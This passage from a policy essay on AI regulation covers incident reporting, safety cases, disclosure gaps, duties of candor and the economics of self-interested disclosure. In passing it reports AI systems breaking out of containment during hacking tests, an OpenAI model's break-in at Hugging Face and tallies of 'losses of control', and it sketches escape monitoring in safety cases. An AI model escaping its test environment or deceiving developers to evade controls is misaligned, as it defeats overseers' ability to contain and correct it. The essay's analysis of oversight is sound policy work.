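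Nobody has reported that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured anyone, so under SB 53 it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Code, by contrast, lists cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for them, although lawyers still dispute whether EU law covers research models.

Neither list includes the date the developer discovered the incident, even though both deadlines run from that date. An official who reads only the required fields can't tell whether the report is late. The form should have separate lines for when the incident happened, when a company system first recorded it, when an employee first noticed it and when the company told somebody outside.

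### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain has long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. SB 53 doesn't require one. The closest requirement in the EU Code is that a developer must justify its conclusion that its model's risks are acceptable.

To write a safety case, a developer keeps dividing the main claim until each part is small enough to support with evidence. For a hacking test, the main claim might be that the model cannot harm outside systems. This could rest on three smaller claims: the test machines have no route to the internet, monitoring would quickly detect a route if one opened, and staff could stop the test before the model did damage. The evidence for these would be, respectively, the result of a connection check from that morning, the alerts from a rehearsed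 escape, and the time staff took to shut the test down. If Anthropic had written such a case before its 2026 tests, it would have had no evidence for the claim about the internet, because it had not checked the connections.

A long argument can be weaker than it looks. If a case depends on ten independent steps and the official is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. The authors may also be too sure of the conclusion before they start. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who worked on the safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. An official should therefore require a section on evidence against the main claim, because authors who want to support the claim are likely to say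 little about that evidence.

### How complete are companies' disclosures?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) already offers a good template for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include reporting the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on during the test, the number of runs, the scores of human experts and any disagreement over what the results mean.

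*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with this standard, which McCaslin had helped to devise. It covered OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of the time. On seven of the 23 criteria, none of the three complied even partly. For example, none stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's capabilities. The companies had written their reports before the standard existed, so they were not ignoring a known rule, but the omissions would still have hampered any outside reader.

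The gaps are much wider in ordinary reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the measurements lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of the basic settings and the outsiders reported about 17%.

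Comparisons between models are also less reliable. Only one party had reported a score for 98% of model-benchmark pairs. Several organizations had reported scores for 181 measurements, and in just over half of these, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. If a procurement officer compares two models using their makers' own scores, the difference may therefore reflect how the models were tested.

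Disclosure has not steadily improved either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 and found that the average had dropped from 58 to about 40 in a year. Changes to the criteria and the addition of new companies probably explain some of the fall, but the index also found companies withholding facts that they used to publish. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models, so a reader can't tell how much of a high test score is due to memorization. IBM scored 95 on the index, which suggests that disclosure on this scale is practical, at least for a company that isn't competing to build the most capable models.

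Companies also change their safety frameworks over time and often don't point out how. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. In the eight revisions with such an account, the developer failed to identify 64% of 392 changes. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general area counts as disclosure. Across all the revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakening changes, compared with 52% of strengthening ones.

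In one case, Google DeepMind had set a danger threshold for AI that speeds up research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes, but the share that went unidentified was no lower after the law took effect (67%, against 60% before), although eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the classification, and no other person checked it independently. When two other Claude models reclassified a sample, the rates changed by only a few points. Whatever the exact rates, an official can easily ask for a marked-up copy that shows every change, and a list of the changes that matter and whether each one loosens or tightens a commitment.

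### How companies can fill in a form and disclose little

The easiest way for a company to avoid making a checkable claim is to write boilerplate. Because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a topic, a paragraph that would suit any developer may be enough to comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that companies often mention outside evaluators without saying much about what they did. An official can test such a sentence by asking the company what finding would show it to be false. If the company can't answer, the official should send the sentence back.

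A company can also hide a gap in a lot of accurate material. The exporter could mention on page 300 of its compliance manual that nobody had visited three data centers. More pages don't reliably mean more disclosure. In Zhu's data, the number of separate changes a developer listed was a better guide than the length of its account to how much it had revealed, though again the sample was small. A limit of one page per claim, with the evidence in an attached index, makes a gap harder to hide.

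The choice of benchmark can mislead even when nobody intends it. OpenAI tested o3 on a set of virology problems, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer from several. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, so the new model seemed no more dangerous in this respect. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have stopped distinguishing between strong models. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation of the harder version when OpenAI reported its results, so there is no sign that OpenAI was hiding the gain. The agency can reduce the risk by naming the version of the test in advance and asking for the results of every version the company ran.

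A missing comparison can have the same effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the new model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Unreported failed tests are the hardest problem to detect. A company could run ten tests and publish only the six whose results it liked. Preregistration prevents this because the company files a dated plan before it starts, so outsiders can later see what is missing. Reuel and colleagues had a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for every benchmark they covered. An official can ask for a numbered log of every test the company began, with a reason for each one it abandoned. For the exporter, this would be a list of every planned site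 visit, including any the cloud firm postponed.

### Protecting trade secrets

Companies object that forms like these would expose trade secrets. They have a point about publication, since rivals would pay for a cloud firm's customer list and criminals would welcome a description of how to get around a model's safeguards. But a company can give this information to an official without publishing it. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes a comment from the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggesting that regulators be allowed to examine models thoroughly even when trade-secret law protects them.

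The usual solution is to let some readers see more than others. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the public may get a summary. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law does not require them to send that text to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction needs some other power to obtain it.

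The exporter's form could have three levels of disclosure. The public would learn that the exporter had checked 50 of 1,250 servers, at two of five sites. The agency would also receive the addresses, serial numbers and photographs. The cloud firm's customer list would stay in the firm's office, where an officer could read it but not copy it. Preparing several versions need not cost much. For AI developers, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests making the public version by redacting the confidential reports that California and New York already require, although it does not estimate the cost.

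Companies may be tempted to redact embarrassing facts by calling them secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators who have seen the unredacted text state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. Readers would then know whether they were missing something important, without learning what it was.

A leak from the agency is a more serious worry, because a government file on the customers of every cloud firm and the weak points of every model would attract spies. SB 53 requires the state to restrict reports on internal models to staff with a specific need to see them. Reading records at the firm's site is safer still, but it takes time from officers who already have too many cases. Agencies should reserve it for records that would do real damage if they leaked, such as customer lists and working jailbreaks.

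## Legal duties to tell the regulator the truth

A duty of candor is a legal duty to tell an authority the truth, including facts whose omission would mislead it. A vice president who signs an exporter's form has little to fear from a false entry unless a law penalizes it. AI firms don't owe one uniform duty of candor. Their obligations depend on the agency and the type of document, and some misleading statements break no rule.

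### What makes up a duty of candor

A law must first specify who owes the duty and to whom, because firms often pass on what others have told them. In the invented example, the exporter has only the foreign cloud firm's word that the 1,250 servers are divided equally among five data centers. If the cloud firm is lying, a law that binds only license applicants would not apply to it.

The law also has to define which statements the duty covers. It may cover only applications and required reports, or it may extend to answers during an investigation, records the company keeps on file, or anything the company says in public.

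Most of these laws require that the statement or omission be material, meaning capable of influencing the official's decision, whether or not it did. If agencies had to prove actual influence, they would seldom win a case, because it is hard to show afterwards why an official made a decision. It would be material if the exporter left out the three data centers that nobody visited, but not if it mistyped one serial number.

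Laws differ most in the state of mind they require for a violation. Suppose the cloud firm had swapped serial plates between servers, so that the exporter's staff unknowingly photographed some machines twice. The exporter's statement "We saw all 50" would then be false. Under a strict rule, the exporter has still broken the law. Under a negligence rule, it has done so only if careful staff would have noticed the swap. If the law requires knowledge, the exporter has broken it only if someone there knew the statement was false.

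The exporter could leave out the unvisited sites by describing only the successful check at data centers 1 and 2, which would be true but misleading, or by saying nothing about checks at all. A ban on misleading statements covers the half-truth but usually not the silence. The US Supreme Court made this distinction for a major securities-fraud rule in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). An official who wants the information therefore has to ask for it directly or point to a rule that requires it.

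In February the exporter might learn that the cloud firm has closed data center 4. The December form was accurate when the vice president signed it, so the exporter has to tell the agency about the closure only if the law includes a duty to correct. The last element is the sanction, which may fall on the company, the person who signed, or both.

### Six provisions compared

The general American law, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, makes it a crime to lie to any branch of the federal government. Two agencies have stricter rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.2 Violations* covers exports, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) covers the nuclear plants it licenses. Two state laws ban misleading statements by frontier developers: California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and the New York State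 Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers for bad answers to its questions.

| Provision | Who owes it, and to whom | State of mind | Omissions | Duty to correct | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Anyone, in any federal matter | Knowing and willful | Concealment by "trick, scheme, or device" | None | Five years in prison, plus a fine |
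| Export rule, 15 C.F.R. 764.2(g) | Anyone, to BIS or another US agency, directly or through others | None stated | Concealing a material fact | Yes, immediately and in writing | Civil fine of $300,000 (before inflation) or twice the transaction's value; loss of export rights; prison if willful |
| Nuclear rule, 10 C.F.R. 50.9 | Applicants and licensees, to the NRC | None stated | Covered, since information must be complete | Within two working days, for facts the company has identified as significant | Civil fine of over $300,000 per violation per day |
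| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to anyone | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable | Covered if they make a statement misleading | None | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to anyone | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Only for the registration filing | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |
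| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Developers of general-purpose models, to the Commission | Intentional or negligent | Covered, since incomplete answers count | None stated | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The federal crime carries the harshest penalty and is the hardest to prove. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" means the speaker knew that lying was unlawful. Prosecutors still win cases. *18 USC Sec. 1001*, from TRAC, a research center that collects federal court data, counts 190 convictions in fiscal 2026, in figures dated March. But if a company's engineers knew the truth and its lawyers wrote its letter to the regulator, the company can be almost impossible to convict unless an insider explains who told whom.

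The export rule is much better suited to a licensing officer. It has no knowledge requirement, and its wording prohibits even immaterial false statements, since the word "material" applies only to falsified or concealed facts. It also covers statements made through other people, so it could apply to the cloud firm's lie to the exporter. BIS treats every statement as continuing in effect, so the exporter would have to report the closure of data center 4 as soon as it received information that would alert a "reasonably prudent person" to it. An official can treat a two-year-old assurance in the file as a claim the exporter is still making.

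The NRC has explained that the nuclear rule exists because the agency's licensing decisions depend largely on information from the company. The approach goes back to a dispute over the North Anna plant in Virginia, whose owner had been slow to tell the agency about a suspected geological fault under the site. In 1978 a federal appeals court agreed with the agency that an omission could be a material false statement and that the company's intent did not matter. AI regulators depend on companies for information in a similar way, but no American law holds frontier developers to the nuclear standard.

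California and New York came closer to a negligence standard. Both laws exempt a misleading statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity does not excuse a developer that should have checked. California legislators added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was pending, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The earlier version of New York's bill barred only "knowingly" false or misleading statements and omissions, and only in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. An amendment removed the word "knowingly" and the express mention of omissions, and extended the ban to statements made anywhere. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amended version as final.

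In both states, the ban on lying about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to large ones. A smaller developer that lied would break the law without risking those penalties. California could perhaps still sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

An early dispute over SB 53 shows that a company's liability can depend on how clearly it words its promises. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputes this. If the framework clearly required the safeguards, both the release and any public claim of compliance could violate SB 53. If the framework is ambiguous, OpenAI can defend both by citing a reading under which it complied.

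The European fine applies only after the Commission has asked a provider for information. The Commission therefore has a reason to send formal requests even when a company has already volunteered documents, because it can then fine the company for a false or incomplete reply, which it may not be able to do for a misleading blog post.

### Facebook's statement about WhatsApp

A European merger case from before the AI Act shows how a negligence rule applies to a technical claim. In August 2014 Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could link the two services' accounts, which would let it combine its data on each person. Facebook said in its notification form that it could not reliably match the accounts automatically, and repeated this on September 23 in reply to a written question.

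The Commission could not inspect Facebook's systems in the time available, but according to Mondaq, third parties told it in 2014 that integration would be relatively easy. The Commission approved the deal without conditions on October 3, and the companies completed it three days later.

The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* describes the events that undermined the claim. On June 30, 2016, Facebook sent the Commission a paper about planned product improvements, which relied on a kind of matching "that was not widely available in 2014". This was weaker than the original claim, because a technology can exist without being widely available. The Commission demanded internal documents in July. In August, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

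The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that automated matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. Facebook also knew that the question mattered to the Commission's assessment. The Commission called Facebook's conduct "at least negligent" and fined it €110 million for two infringements, one in the form and one in the reply.

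That phrase left open whether Facebook had lied. DW's *EU fines Facebook millions over 'misleading' WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reported that Facebook said it had acted in good faith and that its errors were unintentional. Facebook had formally admitted negligence in March 2017, but the admission is weaker evidence because it was part of a cooperation process that reduced the fine, and because negligence was the milder of the two charges. The Commission did not need to find out whether the employees who knew about matching were the ones who had filled in the form. An American prosecutor using section 1001 would have had to identify someone who made the statement knowing it was false.

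EU law lets the Commission revoke an approval that was based on incorrect information for which one of the companies was responsible, a power that the law firm Bird & Bird discusses in *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*. The Commission left the merger approval in place because it had not relied on Facebook's answer alone. In 2014 it had also done an "even if" assessment, which assumed that matching was possible, and had concluded that the merger would still not harm competition, partly because plenty of other companies could still sell targeted advertising.

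In *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2017), BEUC, the European consumers' organization, welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reopened the approval. The Commission was also judging its own earlier work, and would have been embarrassed to find that a false statement had led it to wrongly approve the merger. But it had written the alternative assessment in 2014, before anyone knew the statement was false, which makes its explanation credible. It fined Facebook anyway because the duty to give correct information applies whether or not the information changes the outcome.

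### Do remarks to reporters count?

Jensen Huang made his denials of chip diversion to journalists, so the federal rules probably don't cover them. Section 1001 applies only to matters within the government's jurisdiction, and a press interview normally falls outside it. The export rule covers statements made to BIS "indirectly through any other person", but only during an investigation, in connection with an export document, or in order to bring about an export. It would be a stretch to argue that a chief executive who lobbies for looser rules through the newspapers meets the last condition. The provision more naturally describes a buyer who lies to a shipping agent, who then repeats the lie on a form.

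An official can avoid the legal question by asking the company to adopt or withdraw the remark. A licensing officer could write, "Your chief executive said in May that there was no evidence of diversion. Is that the company's position, and what is it based on?" The reply would be a statement to BIS in connection with an export, so the export rule would plainly cover it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not limit the audience, so a developer can violate them by making a false statement about catastrophic risk to a reporter. They would not cover Huang's remarks, which were about where chips go. Laws that protect the public rather than the regulator may also apply. Securities law covers statements to the press that mislead investors. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a consumer suit over Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions at its suppliers' factories,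 reasoning that the statements could be commercial speech.

California is using the same unfair-competition law against OpenAI. The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites that law and the public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The public list was a half-truth if readers would reasonably have taken it for a full count, but it was incomplete without being misleading if OpenAI presented it as a selection.

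### When an opinion misleads

Companies often phrase a claim as an opinion, as in "we believe our tests are contained". The leading American decision on such statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued.

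The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead by omission. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal document assumes that the company has some proper basis for the belief, such as a lawyer's advice. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, leaving that out may make the opinion misleading. But the Court said a company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, because readers expect it to have considered conflicting evidence.

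*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute and does not bind BIS or a state attorney general applying other laws. But its reasoning carries over well, because an official reading a license application also assumes that somebody checked. Suppose the exporter writes, "We believe that none of the 10,000 chips has been diverted," without disclosing that nobody has visited the sites that should hold 6,000 of them. The omission is probably misleading, because an official would expect such a belief to have a firmer basis. The exporter would have a stronger case if it had sampled servers from the full list and omitted only that four of them had been away from their racks overnight.

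The Court also stressed the setting, since readers expect more care in a formal filing than in a casual remark. This is another reason for regulators to have a company put an executive's off-the-cuff comment in writing.

### Does the law reward not looking?

If a law punishes only knowing falsehoods, a company can protect itself by staying ignorant. American courts respond with the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that courts should treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed there was a high probability that it existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

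The exporter would meet the test if its regional manager warned that data center 4 was probably empty and its lawyers then canceled the visit so that the vice president could keep signing. Never getting around to a visit would not be enough, and most companies that fail to look are in that position. By Anthropic's account of its 2026 tests, nobody at the company believed that the machines were online, so the doctrine would not have applied.

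Export law goes somewhat further by defining knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so. Officials may infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. The March letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes this definition and BIS guidance that "self-blinding" does not protect a company and makes its position worse. The same guidance, which Warren cited in her June letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee), requires an exporter to resolve any red flag, such as a buyer with no plausible use for the product, before shipping. If the exporter ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known.

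Even a strict rule does not cover an exporter that truthfully writes "we have no evidence of diversion" without having looked for any. An official can argue, by analogy with *Omnicare*, that the statement implies a search, but there is less room for dispute if the form requires the company to describe its search.

The nuclear rule has a similar weakness. A licensee must report new safety information within two working days, but it violates this duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a company that never analyzes a worrying reading does not violate it. Other NRC rules partly close this gap by generally requiring companies to evaluate a defect that might create a substantial safety hazard within 60 days. Frontier developers could have a similar duty to review the logs of every hacking test within a fixed time. If Anthropic had been under such a duty, the April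 break-in should have come to light well before late July.

Officer certification can also create a duty to investigate. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify that they know of no material misstatement in their financial reports and that they have evaluated the controls meant to bring material information to them. The second statement matters more, because an executive who avoided finding out can honestly sign the first. For the exporter, a useful certificate would state that the vice president had read the inspection notes, had asked the staff who made the visits whether anything was missing, and would correct the form within two working days if the facts changed. A false certificate would then be hard to blame on a misunderstanding between departments.

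### Will strict duties make companies say less?

Companies object that a strict duty of candor punishes firms for volunteering information, since a developer that shares a preliminary finding may get it wrong, while a silent rival runs no risk. They predict that lawyers will rewrite every engineer's note and officials will receive fewer facts with more caveats. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence of whether this is happening at AI firms. The concern is reasonable, particularly for early warnings, which are useful because they arrive before anybody is sure.

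The law could set a different standard for each kind of statement. A strict rule is fair for license applications and required reports, because officials rely on these most and a company has time to check them. For information that a company volunteers, a rule against knowing or reckless falsehood is enough. SB 53 applies the same standard to a safety framework that took months to write and to an answer in a live interview, although the phrase "reasonable under the circumstances" lets a court treat them differently.

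A regulator can also offer a safe harbor for prompt correction. Under the NRC's enforcement policy, the agency generally takes no action over an inaccurate statement if the company finds and corrects it before the agency has relied on it or asked about it. BIS reduces penalties for exporters that report their own violations, and since 2023 it has counted a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation against the exporter. U.S. pilots who report an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days can usually escape a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA has received more than a million reports through this program, which does not protect anyone who files a false report.

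Under a badly designed safe harbor, a company could make a false claim, obtain its license, and correct the record after the chips had shipped. The protection should therefore end when the official acts on the statement, and it should never cover deliberate lies. Facebook would not have qualified, because its paper on matching reached the Commission in June 2016, more than 20 months after the merger had closed.

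The free-speech objection is weak against laws on statements to officials. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the plurality cited section 1001 as a valid restriction on false speech. The objection is stronger against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they cover public statements. If a chief executive writes in an essay that the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible, a state official could sue over a prediction on a contested political question. Developers may find it safest to stop discussing catastrophic risk in public, and people would then learn less about it.

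In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a related California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Officials can also misuse such powers against their critics. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements, so a developer might reasonably fear a selective lawsuit. The good-faith exception helps, but a company still has to go to court to use it. A legislature could remove most of the problem by limiting the ban on false public statements to facts about the developer's own models, tests and safeguards, which the developer can check.

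### Penalties compared with gains

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from the false statement. Suppose the exporter's new order is worth $200 million and would earn $100 million in profit. The export rules allow a civil fine of twice the transaction's value, or $400 million. If a false application has a one-in-four chance of leading to that fine, the expected cost is $100 million, equal to the profit. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is only $40 million and lying is profitable. Agencies also often settle for much less than the maximum, which lowers the expected cost further.

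The state penalties are far smaller than the EU's relative to the size of the companies they cover. A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, in less than half an hour. The EU's 3% would be $600 million for the same company. Neither state law defines a single violation. If a developer repeated a misleading claim in ten documents and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. The RAISE Act's fine for leaving false information in the separate registration filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

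How violations are counted could matter even more in the case against OpenAI. According to Xinhua, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts can count every misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many brochures and other materials.

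Facebook's fine looked large but was small for a company of its size. IBTimes UK compared it with the company's profits in its headline, *Facebook fined equivalent of just four days' profit over WhatsApp deception*. The maximum was 1% of yearly sales, which York University put at more than €250 million. Rappler gave the fine as $120 million and the price of WhatsApp as $19 billion, so the fine added about 0.6% to the cost of the deal. However, the price doesn't measure what Facebook gained from the false statement. According to the Commission, the merger would have gone through anyway, and an honest answer might have led only to a longer review or some conditions.

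Penalties on individuals can work where fines on companies do not, because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Even a modest personal fine is awkward to explain to an employer. Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents* describes how BIS used its false-statement rule against the head of a small exporter in Washington State.

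For a company that depends on government permission, losing that permission usually costs more than any fine, as Cruise found. BIS can bar a company from exporting altogether. That threat is credible against a small exporter, but hardly against Nvidia, whose chips run much of the American AI industry. The senators propose automatically canceling a particular license after a proven breach, which is a more credible threat because BIS could carry it out without shutting down the company.

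## How far a self-interested statement should change an official's mind

A penalty discourages lying, but the official still has to decide how far to believe a statement. Knowing that the firm gains from being believed doesn't help much, since honest exporters want licenses too. The official should ask whether the firm would have said the same thing if the facts had been bad.

### The likelihood ratio

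The likelihood ratio measures how far a statement should change an official's mind. It is the probability that the firm would make the statement if its claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the statement if the claim were false. A statement with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, and a higher ratio supports the claim. Forensic scientists weigh evidence for the courts this way, under a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024).

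In the invented example, suppose the licensing officer initially believes there is a 20% chance that 200 of the 10,000 chips are gone and an 80% chance that none are. The exporter then writes, "We have no evidence of diversion." If no chips are gone, an exporter like this one would write that sentence 95% of the time. If 200 are gone, it would still write it 85% of the time, because it has probably not looked and wants the sale. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12.

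In a group of 1,000 such exporters, 200 would be missing chips, and 170 of those would write the sentence. Of the other 800, 760 would write it. The officer would then have 930 identical letters, 170 of them (18%) from exporters with missing chips. The letter therefore lowers the officer's estimate only from 20% to 18%.

Now suppose that the exporter draws 100 serial numbers at random from its full list of 1,250 servers, looks for each of those servers, and reports the result under a rule that punishes false answers. The 200 missing chips would fill 25 servers, and a sample of 100 would miss all 25 about 12% of the time. Suppose also that an exporter that finds a gap lies about it one time in seven, which adds about 13 percentage points. An exporter with missing chips would then report "none found" only 25% of the time. Of the 200 exporters with missing chips, 50 would report it, along with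 the same 760 of the others, so about 6% of the 810 exporters reporting "none found" would have missing chips. The likelihood ratio rises to 3.8.

Although an assurance that almost every exporter gives is weak evidence, a refusal to give it is a bad sign. Of the 70 exporters who would not write even the bare assurance, 30 (43%) have missing chips. Of the 190 who would not report a clean search, 150 (79%) have missing chips.

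Repeating a bare assurance adds almost nothing, because an exporter that gave it once without checking would give it again. An officer who received the same assurance in ten letters and multiplied by 1.12 for each one would mistakenly bring the estimate down to about 8%.

### When silence gives a firm away

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes a game in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The firm can withhold facts but can't misstate them, because the regulator can check whatever the firm discloses. Milgrom credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

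Imagine five exporters that are missing 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 chips. The officer knows these five figures but not which exporter has which. If all five stay silent, the officer assumes the average, 200, for each. The exporters missing 0 and 100 can do better by proving their figures, so they do. The average for the remaining three is now 300, so the exporter missing 200 does the same. That leaves an average of 350, so the exporter missing 300 also proves its figure. Only the exporter missing 400 is still silent, and the officer can infer its figure from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

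It depends on the strong assumption, which Milgrom stated openly, that the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding something. In effect, the regulator can verify the firm's claim that it has reported everything it knows.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers nevertheless keep quiet. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has any news. A manager with bad news can then say nothing and pass for one with no news, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) explain in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*.

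Suppose that half of all exporters have never counted their chips, and the officer can't tell which half. Exporters that know they are missing 0, 100 or 200 chips still prove it. Those missing 300 or 400 now stay silent, because the officer's best estimate for a silent exporter is only about 243 missing chips. That estimate averages the exporters that are hiding something with the larger number that never counted, so an exporter missing 400 chips looks much better than it should.

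The officer can undo much of this by asking whether the exporter has counted, with a penalty for lying. If the exporter has counted and won't give the result, the officer can assume the worst. The date of the count also matters. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, a 2026 paper, models firms that can pay to certify how recent their information is. Only firms with fresh information pay, so an undated count is probably old.

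### When a duty to disclose discourages looking

Forcing firms to disclose what they know can leave them knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Investigating is worth less to a firm that must publish whatever it finds than to one that can withhold bad results, so fewer firms investigate when disclosure is mandatory. The public then sees everything firms learn, but firms learn less, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better.

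Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to investigate, and that a duty to disclose is desirable when the seller investigates. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* showed that this duty is no longer ideal if owners already know more about their assets before they investigate. Exporters usually know more about their customers than an official does, so a duty to disclose may discourage them from investigating.

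Polinsky and Shavell add that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. Actual testing rules are narrower. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. If BIS required exporters to look for 100 randomly chosen servers, the exporters would learn whether any of those were missing, but they could still avoid learning who rents the computing power.

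Heavier penalties for silence don't always increase disclosure either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller may disclose less often as damages rise or as buyers become more likely to detect the withholding. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. A licensing officer receives no compensation if chips disappear, so the result probably doesn't apply well to fines, but it is a reason not to assume that disclosure will rise in proportion to the fine.

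### Talk that nobody can check

So far the firm could hide facts but not invent them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the opposite case, now known as cheap talk, in which the speaker can make any claim and the listener cannot check it. The paper finds that the speaker will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that the talk becomes more informative as the two sides' interests become more alike.

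Suppose that any number of missing chips from 0 to 400 is equally likely. The officer wants to guess the number correctly, and the exporter wants the guess to be 40 below the truth. The exporter can't credibly give an exact figure, because it would always understate it, but it can credibly say whether the number is above or below 280. The officer then guesses the middle of the range, which is 140 if the exporter says "below" and 340 if it says "above". An exporter missing exactly 280 chips wants the officer to guess 240, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no preference between the two answers. An exporter missing fewer chips prefers "below" and one missing more prefers "above", so the exporter tells the truth in either case.

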